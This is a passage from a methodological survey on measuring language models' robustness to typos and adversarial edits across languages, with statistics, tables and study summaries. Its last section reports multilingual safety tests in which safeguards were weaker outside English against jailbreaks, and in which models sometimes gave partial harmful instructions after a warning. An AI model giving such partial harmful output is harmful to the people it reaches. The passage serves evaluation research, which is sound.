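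No fixed ratio can match perturbation strength between the two languages either, because the effect of swapping letters also varies within a language. *The flexibility of letter-position flexibility* reports that swapped letters were especially disruptive in Hebrew words built on a consonant root. In *Parafoveal processing of orthographic, morphological, and semantic information during reading Arabic*, readers saw an altered preview of a word just before their eyes reached it. Swapping root letters slowed them down, and a swap that produced another real root slowed them more than an unrelated preview did.

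Spacing may also affect how strong a perturbation is. *Reading without spaces* predicts that swapped letters disrupt reading more in text without spaces, where readers depend more on recognising each word, but it notes that two earlier experiments had contradictory results.

A tester can use human results to adjust the edits until people's scores drop by the same amount in each language. It is usually easier to leave the edits unchanged and compare the model's drop with the human drop. Suppose swapping letters lowers readers' scores by 1% in English and 12% in Hebrew, and a model's scores by 10% and 18%. The model's drop is larger in Hebrew, but it exceeds the human drop by nine points in English and only six in Hebrew. Much of the model's drop in Hebrew would then come from the edits making the text harder to read, rather than from the model being weaker in Hebrew.

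The people should answer the same questions as the model, without a time limit. Velan and Frost's readers saw each word only briefly, and someone with time to look again might recover many of the Hebrew words.

None of these measures suits every purpose. A company that wants to know how well its chatbot serves Hebrew speakers should test it with the typos those speakers actually make, at the rate they make them, even if that test is harder than the English one. Matching the strength of perturbations matters when comparing how well a model handles the same difficulty in different languages.

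### Correcting scores for guessing

Scores can mislead even when the edits are equally strong. Suppose a model takes a test with four choices per question, so guessing gets 25%. After perturbation, its score falls from 85% to 77% in English and from 45% to 41% in another language. The drop in points is larger in English (8 versus 4), but the model loses a larger share of its margin above guessing in the other language (20% versus 13%).

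| Measure | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in points | 8 | 4 |
| Relative drop | 8/85 = 9.4% | 4/45 = 8.9% |
| Loss above chance | 8/60 = 13.3% | 4/20 = 20% |

The English loss is twice as large in points and slightly larger as a relative drop. But the model had only 20 points above the guessing level in the other language, and it lost a fifth of them. If $b$ is the score from guessing, then

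$$\text{loss above chance} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - b}$$

One way to interpret this is to assume that the model either answers correctly without guessing or picks one of the four options at random. It would then have answered 80% of the English questions without guessing before the perturbation and 69% after it. In the other language, this share would have fallen from 27% to 21%.

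Researchers already correct ordinary scores in this way. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training data for Arabic, Hindi and Turkish models, converts each raw score $s$ to $(s-b)/(1-b)$, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Calculating the ordinary relative drop from these converted scores gives the formula above. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the correction to each question separately because the number of choices varies. With four choices, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/3.

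Correcting for chance can make a large difference. On Lee and Lee's four-choice Korean exam questions, swapping letters within blocks lowered accuracy by 4.2 points from 47.3%. This is a loss of 9% of the original accuracy, but 19% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

Measuring loss as a share of the score above chance works badly when scores are close to the guessing level. On a four-choice test, a fall from 27% to 26% would be a 50% loss, though it may be only one question in a hundred. Models also don't guess evenly, since they may favor the first option or rule out an absurd one. A tester can avoid the worst cases by setting a minimum clean score in advance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) limits its main findings on noise to the 28 of its 41 models with clean accuracy above 0.3, and gives the losses in points.

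### Missing edits, changed answers and uneven translations

A program may be able to make the planned edits to fewer questions in some languages than in others. Suppose it can alter every question in one language but only 40% in another, and a model loses 10% of its score on the altered questions in both. If the altered questions were originally as easy as the rest, the model's overall score will drop by 10% in the first language and 4% in the second. The model will look more robust in the second language only because most of the questions were not altered.

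The eleven-language test of word endings had this problem, since it made far more edits in Russian than in any other language. Jayanthi and Pratapa also grouped the altered sentences by number of edits and measured the share whose translation stayed exactly the same. As the number of edits grew, this share soon fell to zero in Ukrainian but fell more slowly in Russian, even though Russian had seemed by far the more fragile of the two when measured by overall drop. An unchanged translation isn't always correct, however, because some edits changed the sentence's meaning.

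Edits that change the correct answer distort a comparison when they are more common in one language. If edits change the answer to 2% of English questions and 8% of Russian ones, a model that understands everything perfectly will seem to lose 2% in English and 8% in Russian. For English, Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. The participants judged that 94% of the texts with edits meant to be harmless were understandable and had kept their meaning, and that 49% of those with riskier edits no longer made sense. These percentages could be very different in a language with case endings.

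Uneven translations are harder to detect, since they affect the clean questions too. The maths questions in Zhao and colleagues' typo tests came from one multilingual set for most languages but from separate adaptations for Arabic and Hindi. A bad translation can make the measured drop in accuracy smaller or larger. If a mistranslation makes a question unanswerable, the model will probably get it wrong with or without a typo, so the question adds nothing to the drop. If the wording is clumsy but the question is still answerable, the model may have fewer clues for working out a misspelt word, which would increase the drop.

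### A procedure for comparing languages

1. Use the same questions in every language, and have someone translate them back to check the content. Translated text may still read differently from text written in the language, so it helps to add some original questions. The eye-movement collection described in *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* has five closely translated texts per language and seven that local teams wrote on the same topics.

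2. Report how many questions and words the program actually changed, and give the drop for the changed questions separately. For the main comparison, keep only questions that it could change in every language.

3. Test several strengths. Researchers disagree about how much character noise people can read through, and *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) argues that a test at a single level may land on one that people can't understand. Plot the losses against the share of words and again against chrF. If Finnish has the larger loss on both plots, the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. Repeat the random edits as well. Clouâtre and colleagues trained each model five times on most tasks and made five random versions of each perturbation, for 25 results per setting.

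4. Have native speakers check that the answers still hold. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), two people answer each altered question from the passage, and a third answers it if they disagree. Use the same instructions in every language, because the results depend heavily on them. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that only 59% of the texts from one attack and 50% from another kept their label, but warns that such rates vary between papers with the instructions and the strictness of the judges. If a question fails in one language, remove it from all of them.

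5. Measure a human baseline on clean and altered questions, with different people seeing the two versions of each question. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) treats a difference in human accuracy between original and altered texts as a sign that many edits are invalid. But people may also score lower because the text is hard to read, so this step can't replace the check in step 4. The clean scores are useful in themselves, since they can reveal a bad translation. With about 100 readers per language, Liversedge and colleagues found comprehension scores of 88% in Chinese, 85% in English and 83% in Finnish, and the differences were not statistically significant.

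6. Give an interval for each drop and for the difference between languages. A common method is the bootstrap. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has a new test of the same size. It keeps the clean and altered results for each question together, across all languages, and recalculates the drops. After it has done this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

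A difference between languages that looks clear from the averages can fall within the margin of error. Suppose the four-choice test had 1,000 questions in each language. In English, the model lost 100 right answers and gained 20. In the other language, it lost 70 and gained 30. The approximate 95% intervals for the loss above chance are 10% to 17% in English and 11% to 29% in the other language. The two losses differ by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. If the two sets of results are independent, establishing a gap of this size would take more than 2,200 questions per language.

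Scores vary between repeated runs of a model as well as between test questions. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) separated both kinds of variation from the variation between languages. They left out automatically translated datasets, which they thought could skew the results. On the task of finding names in text, they concluded that a single dataset can't distinguish two models whose F1 scores differ by less than 3 to 4 points. If a perturbation lowers a model's score by two points in one language and four in another, the difference could easily fall within that margin.

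When four models answered questions in a dozen languages, each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages, but only about 1 point within a language. The method of averaging also affected the ranking. In simulated repeats, Gemma 2 9B beat Clarus 7B 75.5% of the time by the ordinary average, but only 5.1% of the time by the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores.

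Anyone making a claim about a type of language, such as agglutinative languages, therefore needs to test several languages of that type. Adding questions in Finnish narrows the interval for Finnish but gives no information about Turkish. Sälevä and colleagues tested the effect of using fewer datasets by repeatedly drawing 10 of their 61 name-finding datasets. With all 61 datasets, the average advantage of one training method over another was about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence. With only 10, it was 1.35 times the standard error, too little to rule out chance.

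## Whether a result in English predicts the result in another language

Testers could skip much of the work of a proper comparison if an English result predicted the results in other languages. But an English result can support four claims about another language, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim based on English tests | Evidence needed in the other language |
|---|---|
| This model is robust | A similarly small loss from edits of matched strength, in a model that does well on clean text |
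| One model is more robust than another | The same order when both take the same test |
| One perturbation does more harm than another | The same order, with speakers confirming that both edits keep the answer |
| A remedy works | A smaller loss after the remedy, without a lower clean score |

### How much a model loses

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, took errors in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history. They compared successive versions of pages and kept pairs of removed and added words that differed by one character edit. The number of pairs per language ranged from 3,300 in Hindi to 15,000 in German. They then replaced words in test sentences with these errors, aiming for a fifth of the words and at most four per sentence.

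These errors include grammatical mistakes as well as typos. In one French example, *je veux* ("I want") became *je veut*, which uses the verb form for "he" or "she". Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues don't report having native speakers check the altered sentences.

They trained nine models on all the languages together and tested them on three tasks. Errors lowered scores by less than one point on average in intent classification, where a model works out what a user wants, such as playing an album. In finding and classifying names, scores fell by an average of 1.9 to 8.3 points. That task used simulated keyboard slips because Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelt names. Scores on inference fell by 4.4 to 6.5 points, partly because its longer texts contained about three times as many errors. The table gives the loss in accuracy on inference, in points.

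| Model (parameters) | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (0.2 billion) | 10.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| XLM-R (0.3 billion) | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| mT5 (0.3 billion) | 8.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| mT5 (0.6 billion) | 10.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| mT5 (1.2 billion) | 8.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
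| mT5 (3.7 billion) | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| BLOOM (7 billion) | 7.1 | – | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | – |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | – | – |
| mT5 (13 billion) | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| *Share of words altered* | 14% | 13% | 11% | 11% | 9% | 15% |

Every model's performance dropped most in English, although Falcon's dropped just as much in German. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues concluded from their tests with keyboard typos that English is among the most robust languages.

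The English test was harder in some ways. It damaged almost twice as many verbs as the German, Spanish or French test, and less than half as many words like "the". It also altered a larger share of words than the Hindi test. Relative to the share of words altered, the largest mT5 was least robust in Hindi. It lost 0.55 points there for each percent of words altered, compared with 0.38 in English, 0.34 to 0.38 in German, Spanish and French, and 0.22 in Turkish.

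Increasing model size also didn't reduce the effect of noise equally across languages. When mT5 grew from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the accuracy it lost to noise fell by about half in English but stayed at 5.1 points in Hindi. Accuracy on noisy Hindi still rose by almost ten points because the larger model was better at Hindi in general.

A small loss in performance can also occur because the model knows the language poorly. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, studied 13 language pairs, each matching a widely used language with one that has less available text. They trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R to find names, using text either in the smaller language or only in the larger one. They then took names and surrounding words that both languages shared and replaced them with words found only in the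 smaller one.

On Welsh text, the score of multilingual BERT trained on Welsh fell from 92.6 to 75.0 after the edits, while the version trained on English fell only from 62.5 to 61.6. Across the 13 pairs, models trained in the smaller language lost an average of 16.7 points, compared with 4.4 for those trained in the larger one. Manafi and Krishnaswamy suggest that models trained in the larger language may benefit from stronger representations learned from it. But the English-trained model had already missed many Welsh names before the edits, and it still scored 13 points below the Welsh-trained model after them. On a second task, choosing the right title for a section of text, models trained in the larger language lost at least as much as the others.

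Manafi and Krishnaswamy found that models' scores on names generally fell more when the two languages shared more vocabulary. This suggests that the models had partly memorised shared names instead of recognising names from their context. However, the replacements weren't equally difficult. When the researchers replaced place names in Sicilian, the Italian-trained model's score rose from 63.7 to 80.2. They think the new names were easier to mark because they were shorter.

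*Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) covers far more languages: 29 with little available text, 33 with a medium amount and 8 with a lot. Lent trained over 3,000 classifiers to identify the topic of a sentence, using one set of sentences from Wikimedia sites and another from the Bible. Four of the eight main models were Goldfish models, which are small and trained on a single language, and the other four were multilingual. The table gives the success rate of a word-replacement attack on the 45 languages that all eight models had seen in training.

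| Model | Wikimedia: little text | Medium | A lot | Bible: little text | Medium | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of text | 84% | 90% | 77% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| Goldfish, 10 MB | 84% | 85% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 56% | 54% | 43% | 62% | 73% | 70% |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB | 50% | 45% | 34% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Multilingual BERT | 57% | 50% | 45% | 63% | 72% | 68% |
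| XLM-R base | 44% | 41% | 29% | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| XLM-R large | 39% | 34% | 26% | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| Glot500 | 42% | 45% | 33% | 52% | 58% | 54% |

On the Wikimedia sentences, every model was more vulnerable in languages with little text than in languages with a lot. On the Bible sentences, most models were about as robust in languages with little text as in the others, or slightly more robust. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the test set, and only eight of the 45 languages have little text.

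Lent concludes that models for a single language are often too small to be secure, and that training on many languages helps but doesn't guarantee security. All the multilingual models were larger than the Goldfish models, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of size and of training on many languages. Lent therefore added three models trained on 4 to 26 related languages. They did not consistently beat single-language models of similar size, which suggests that extra languages don't help much by themselves.

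Speakers checked ten altered sentences in each of eight languages. They judged that 75 of the 80 kept their topic, but only 29 were both fluent and grammatical. Ten sentences per language are too few to show whether the attack changed meanings more often in one language than in another.

Together, these studies give little support for using the loss measured in English to estimate the loss in another language. The loss in the other language may be larger or smaller, and the studies differ on which is more common.

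### Which model is more robust

The ranking of models could carry over from English to another language even if the size of the loss doesn't. Rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if two languages put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The left half of the next table compares English with the other languages in the Wikipedia-edit study, using the relative drop on inference for the seven models that cover all six languages.

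The right half uses *IndicSentEval*, a test of nine multilingual models in six South Asian languages. Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict grammatical facts, such as the gender of the main verb, from each model's representation of a sentence. They then altered the sentences in 13 ways and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. They did not alter any English sentences, so the comparison is with Hindi.

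| Wikipedia errors: compared with English | Rank correlation | *IndicSentEval*: compared with Hindi | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.96 | Marathi | 0.98 |
| French | 0.82 | Malayalam | 0.97 |
| German | 0.75 | Kannada | 0.58 |
| Turkish | 0.54 | Urdu | 0.09 |
| Hindi | −0.21 | Telugu | −0.37 |

The models' ranking in English predicted their ranking in Spanish well, but didn't predict their ranking in Hindi at all. With only seven models, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be due to chance. Five of the seven also belong to the same family.

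In *IndicSentEval*, similarity between languages doesn't explain which ones rank the same models as most robust. Hindi and Urdu are close to being one spoken language in two scripts, yet their model rankings are almost unrelated, while Malayalam, from a different language family, has nearly the same ranking as Hindi. MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages, was the least robust of the nine models in Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam and Marathi, and the most robust in Telugu.

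Some of this may come from the test. One of the 13 changes deletes every verb, but the classifier still has to give the verb's gender. Another deletes nouns, but the classifier still has to give the original sentence length. A model that represents the changed sentence accurately should do badly on both. The Telugu scores are also close together, between 0.90 and 0.99, so small differences determine their order.

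Lent's results are more encouraging. The eight models rank almost the same in languages with a lot of text as in languages with little, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on the Wikimedia sentences and 0.96 on the Bible sentences. But averaging over groups of languages hides differences between individual ones. The models also range from very weak to fairly strong, which makes their order easy to reproduce. Among *TokSuite*'s 14 closely matched models, the correlation between losses from noise in English and in the other languages is only about 0.4.

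English can therefore probably identify a much weaker model, but it can't reliably decide between two similar ones.

How robust a model looks can also depend on whether its drop is measured in points or as a share of its score on clean text. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues call mT5 the most robust family because it lost the fewest points. In finding names, the largest mT5 lost 1.9 points and multilingual BERT lost 3.9. But mT5 scored only 45.2 on clean text, compared with 90.2 for BERT, so both lost 4.3% of their clean-text scores. BLOOM lost 14%, so it was weak on that task by either measure.

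### Which perturbation does more harm

Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, applied the same four changes to name-finding tests in English, German and Hindi. They shuffled names of the same type around the test set, inserted new people and places from a list, used a masked language model to rewrite up to three other words per sentence, and combined the shuffling with the rewriting. The table gives relative drops in performance on two collections, CoNLL (news) and MultiCoNER (encyclopedia sentences, questions and search queries).

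| Change | English, CoNLL | German, CoNLL | English, MultiCoNER | German, MultiCoNER | Hindi, MultiCoNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names shuffled | 4% | 4% | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| New names | 8% | 2% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Other words rewritten | 8% | 6% | 7% | 24% | 16% |
| Shuffled and rewritten | 10% | 10% | 5% | 29% | 23% |

In every column, rewriting other words did more harm than shuffling names. The effect of new names was less predictable. They did more harm than shuffled names in English news and less in German news, but on MultiCoNER they did less harm in English and more in German. Someone with only one collection could easily have mistaken either pattern for a difference between the languages.

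Comparing the columns also requires caution because the English systems used models built for English name-finding, while the German and Hindi ones used multilingual BERT. Srinivasan and Vajjala also acknowledge that nothing ensured the rewritten sentences were grammatical.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy's results show a similar pattern with exceptions. In 10 of the 13 smaller languages, replacing shared names hurt multilingual BERT trained in that language more than replacing shared context words did. In Farsi, new names lowered its score from 90.3 to 86.5, but new context words lowered it to 60.8. A Farsi speaker found that the words the models treated as close in meaning often only rhymed or shared some letters, so many of these edits probably changed the meaning of the text.

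Of the 13 edits in *IndicSentEval*, keeping only the verbs was the most harmful in Marathi and the least harmful in Hindi and Malayalam. The ranking with the broadest support is still from Clouâtre and colleagues, who found that breaking up neighbouring characters generally does more harm than moving text a long way. A broad ranking like this can hold in another language, but the order of two particular edits often depends on the language, the test set and how well the edits work in that language.

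### Whether a remedy carries over

Most remedies expose a model to errors during training, which might not help in another language if people make different errors there. For *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022), Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues asked language experts to sort errors taken mainly from Wikipedia edits. Misspellings occurred in many languages, but mix-ups between words that sound alike appeared only in Chinese, and wrongly converted characters only in Japanese.

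The experts also judged noise to be realistic with errors in up to 20% of words in German, 10% in French and Spanish, and 5% in Hindi. Cooper Stickland and colleagues left Chinese and Japanese out of the main tests because too many of the altered sentences looked unrealistic.

They trained models on each task in English and tested them in several languages, with two remedies for noise. One was to add artificial errors, such as typos and abbreviations, to the English training data. The other, Robust Contrastive Pretraining, came before the task training and used pairs of sentences from before and after a correction, in many languages. It trains the model to give the two versions similar vectors. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors of the two versions, the loss is

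$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(v_i, v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\text{sim}(v_i, v_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $k$ runs over the other sentences in the batch, including $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. (The printed formula omits $\tau$ from the numerator, apparently by mistake.) The loss is small when the two versions are close together and unrelated sentences are far away. The model also practises filling in hidden words in both versions.

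The next table gives XLM-R's scores on noisy text, averaged over languages. Slot labelling means marking the words that give a detail, such as the departure city in a question about flights.

| Task | No remedy | English noise | Multilingual pretraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight questions: intent | 89.7 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Flight questions: slots | 62.3 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 80.7 |
| Assistant requests: intent | 90.5 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
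| Assistant requests: slots | 61.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| Finding names | 69.5 | – | 72.4 | – |
| Inference | 74.4 | – | 75.1 | – |

Only the experiment with English noise measures transfer from English, because the multilingual pretraining used corrections in the test languages themselves. English noise raised the slot score on flight questions by an average of 12.3 points across five languages, including English. The benefit extended beyond English, since even a perfect English score would leave the other four languages with an average gain of at least eight points.

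Cooper Stickland and colleagues give no scores on clean text for English noise alone, so it is less clear that the benefit was robustness. The model may just have become better at labelling slots. With both remedies, the slot score on clean flight questions rose from 71.5 to 84.1 and the relative drop shrank from 13% to 4%, so the combination made the model more robust as well as more accurate. For finding names, the pretraining reduced the relative drop only from 6.3% to 5.2%.

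Most of the gain from the pretraining came from training on text with errors rather than from the contrastive loss. Pretraining on the same text without that loss gave nearly the same results, between 1.0 point worse and 0.2 points better.

A developer can also repeat a remedy separately in each language. Srinivasan and Vajjala added altered sentences to the training data in English, German and Hindi, and either trained a new model from scratch or trained the existing one further. Both methods raised scores on altered text in all three languages. In German and Hindi, but not in English, training from scratch gave higher scores than further training, so the English result would not have predicted the better method for the other two languages.

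However, the relative drop was slightly smaller after extra training than after training from scratch, in both German (3.6% against 4.5%) and Hindi (14% against 17%). Some of the higher scores may also come from overlap between the training and test data, because the sentences added to training were altered copies of test sentences.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained BLOOM to find names in noisy text, which nearly halved the gap between clean and noisy scores in English, Spanish and French. But scores on clean text fell by about two points in each language, while scores on noisy text rose by 0.5 points in English, 1.6 in French and 2.7 in Spanish. In English, most of the apparent gain in robustness came from lower scores on clean text.

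The claim that training on noise helps has better support across languages than the other three claims, at least for scores on noisy text. The evidence comes mostly from older models and from languages with plenty of text, with Hindi as the main exception.

### Judging answers in other languages

The tasks above have fixed answers that a program can check. Tests of chatbots often require judging free text, and testers increasingly use another language model to do this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, in which government AI safety institutes examined how well this kind of judging works. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages and checked whether the models handled them safely. This isn't a perturbation test, since it changes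 the whole language of the prompt, but it addresses the similar question of whether a result in English holds in other languages.

By human judgement, both models stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results in every language. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules.

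*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier summary of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the automatic judge's scores looked fairly similar across languages. But people who reviewed the answers found discrepancies in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. A tester who relied on the automatic scores could therefore have concluded too readily that the English result carried over to the other languages.

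Some answers were probably hard to classify. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct refusal, which would sound impolite. In Telugu, Malay and some other languages, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. The human judgements were imperfect too, because most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

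*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety judgements with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable agreement, but GPT-4o's errors could still be larger than many of the losses that perturbation tests are meant to measure.

A lenient judge can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose perturbation lowers the true share of correct answers from 80% to 70% in both English and Telugu, a relative drop of 12.5%. If the judge is accurate in English but accepts 30% of wrong answers in Telugu, the Telugu scores will be 86% and 79%, a relative drop of about 8%. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a checklist item on whether people evaluated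 at least a subset of the answers in each language. In a perturbation test, that subset should include answers to both clean and altered questions, because the judge may make different errors on each.
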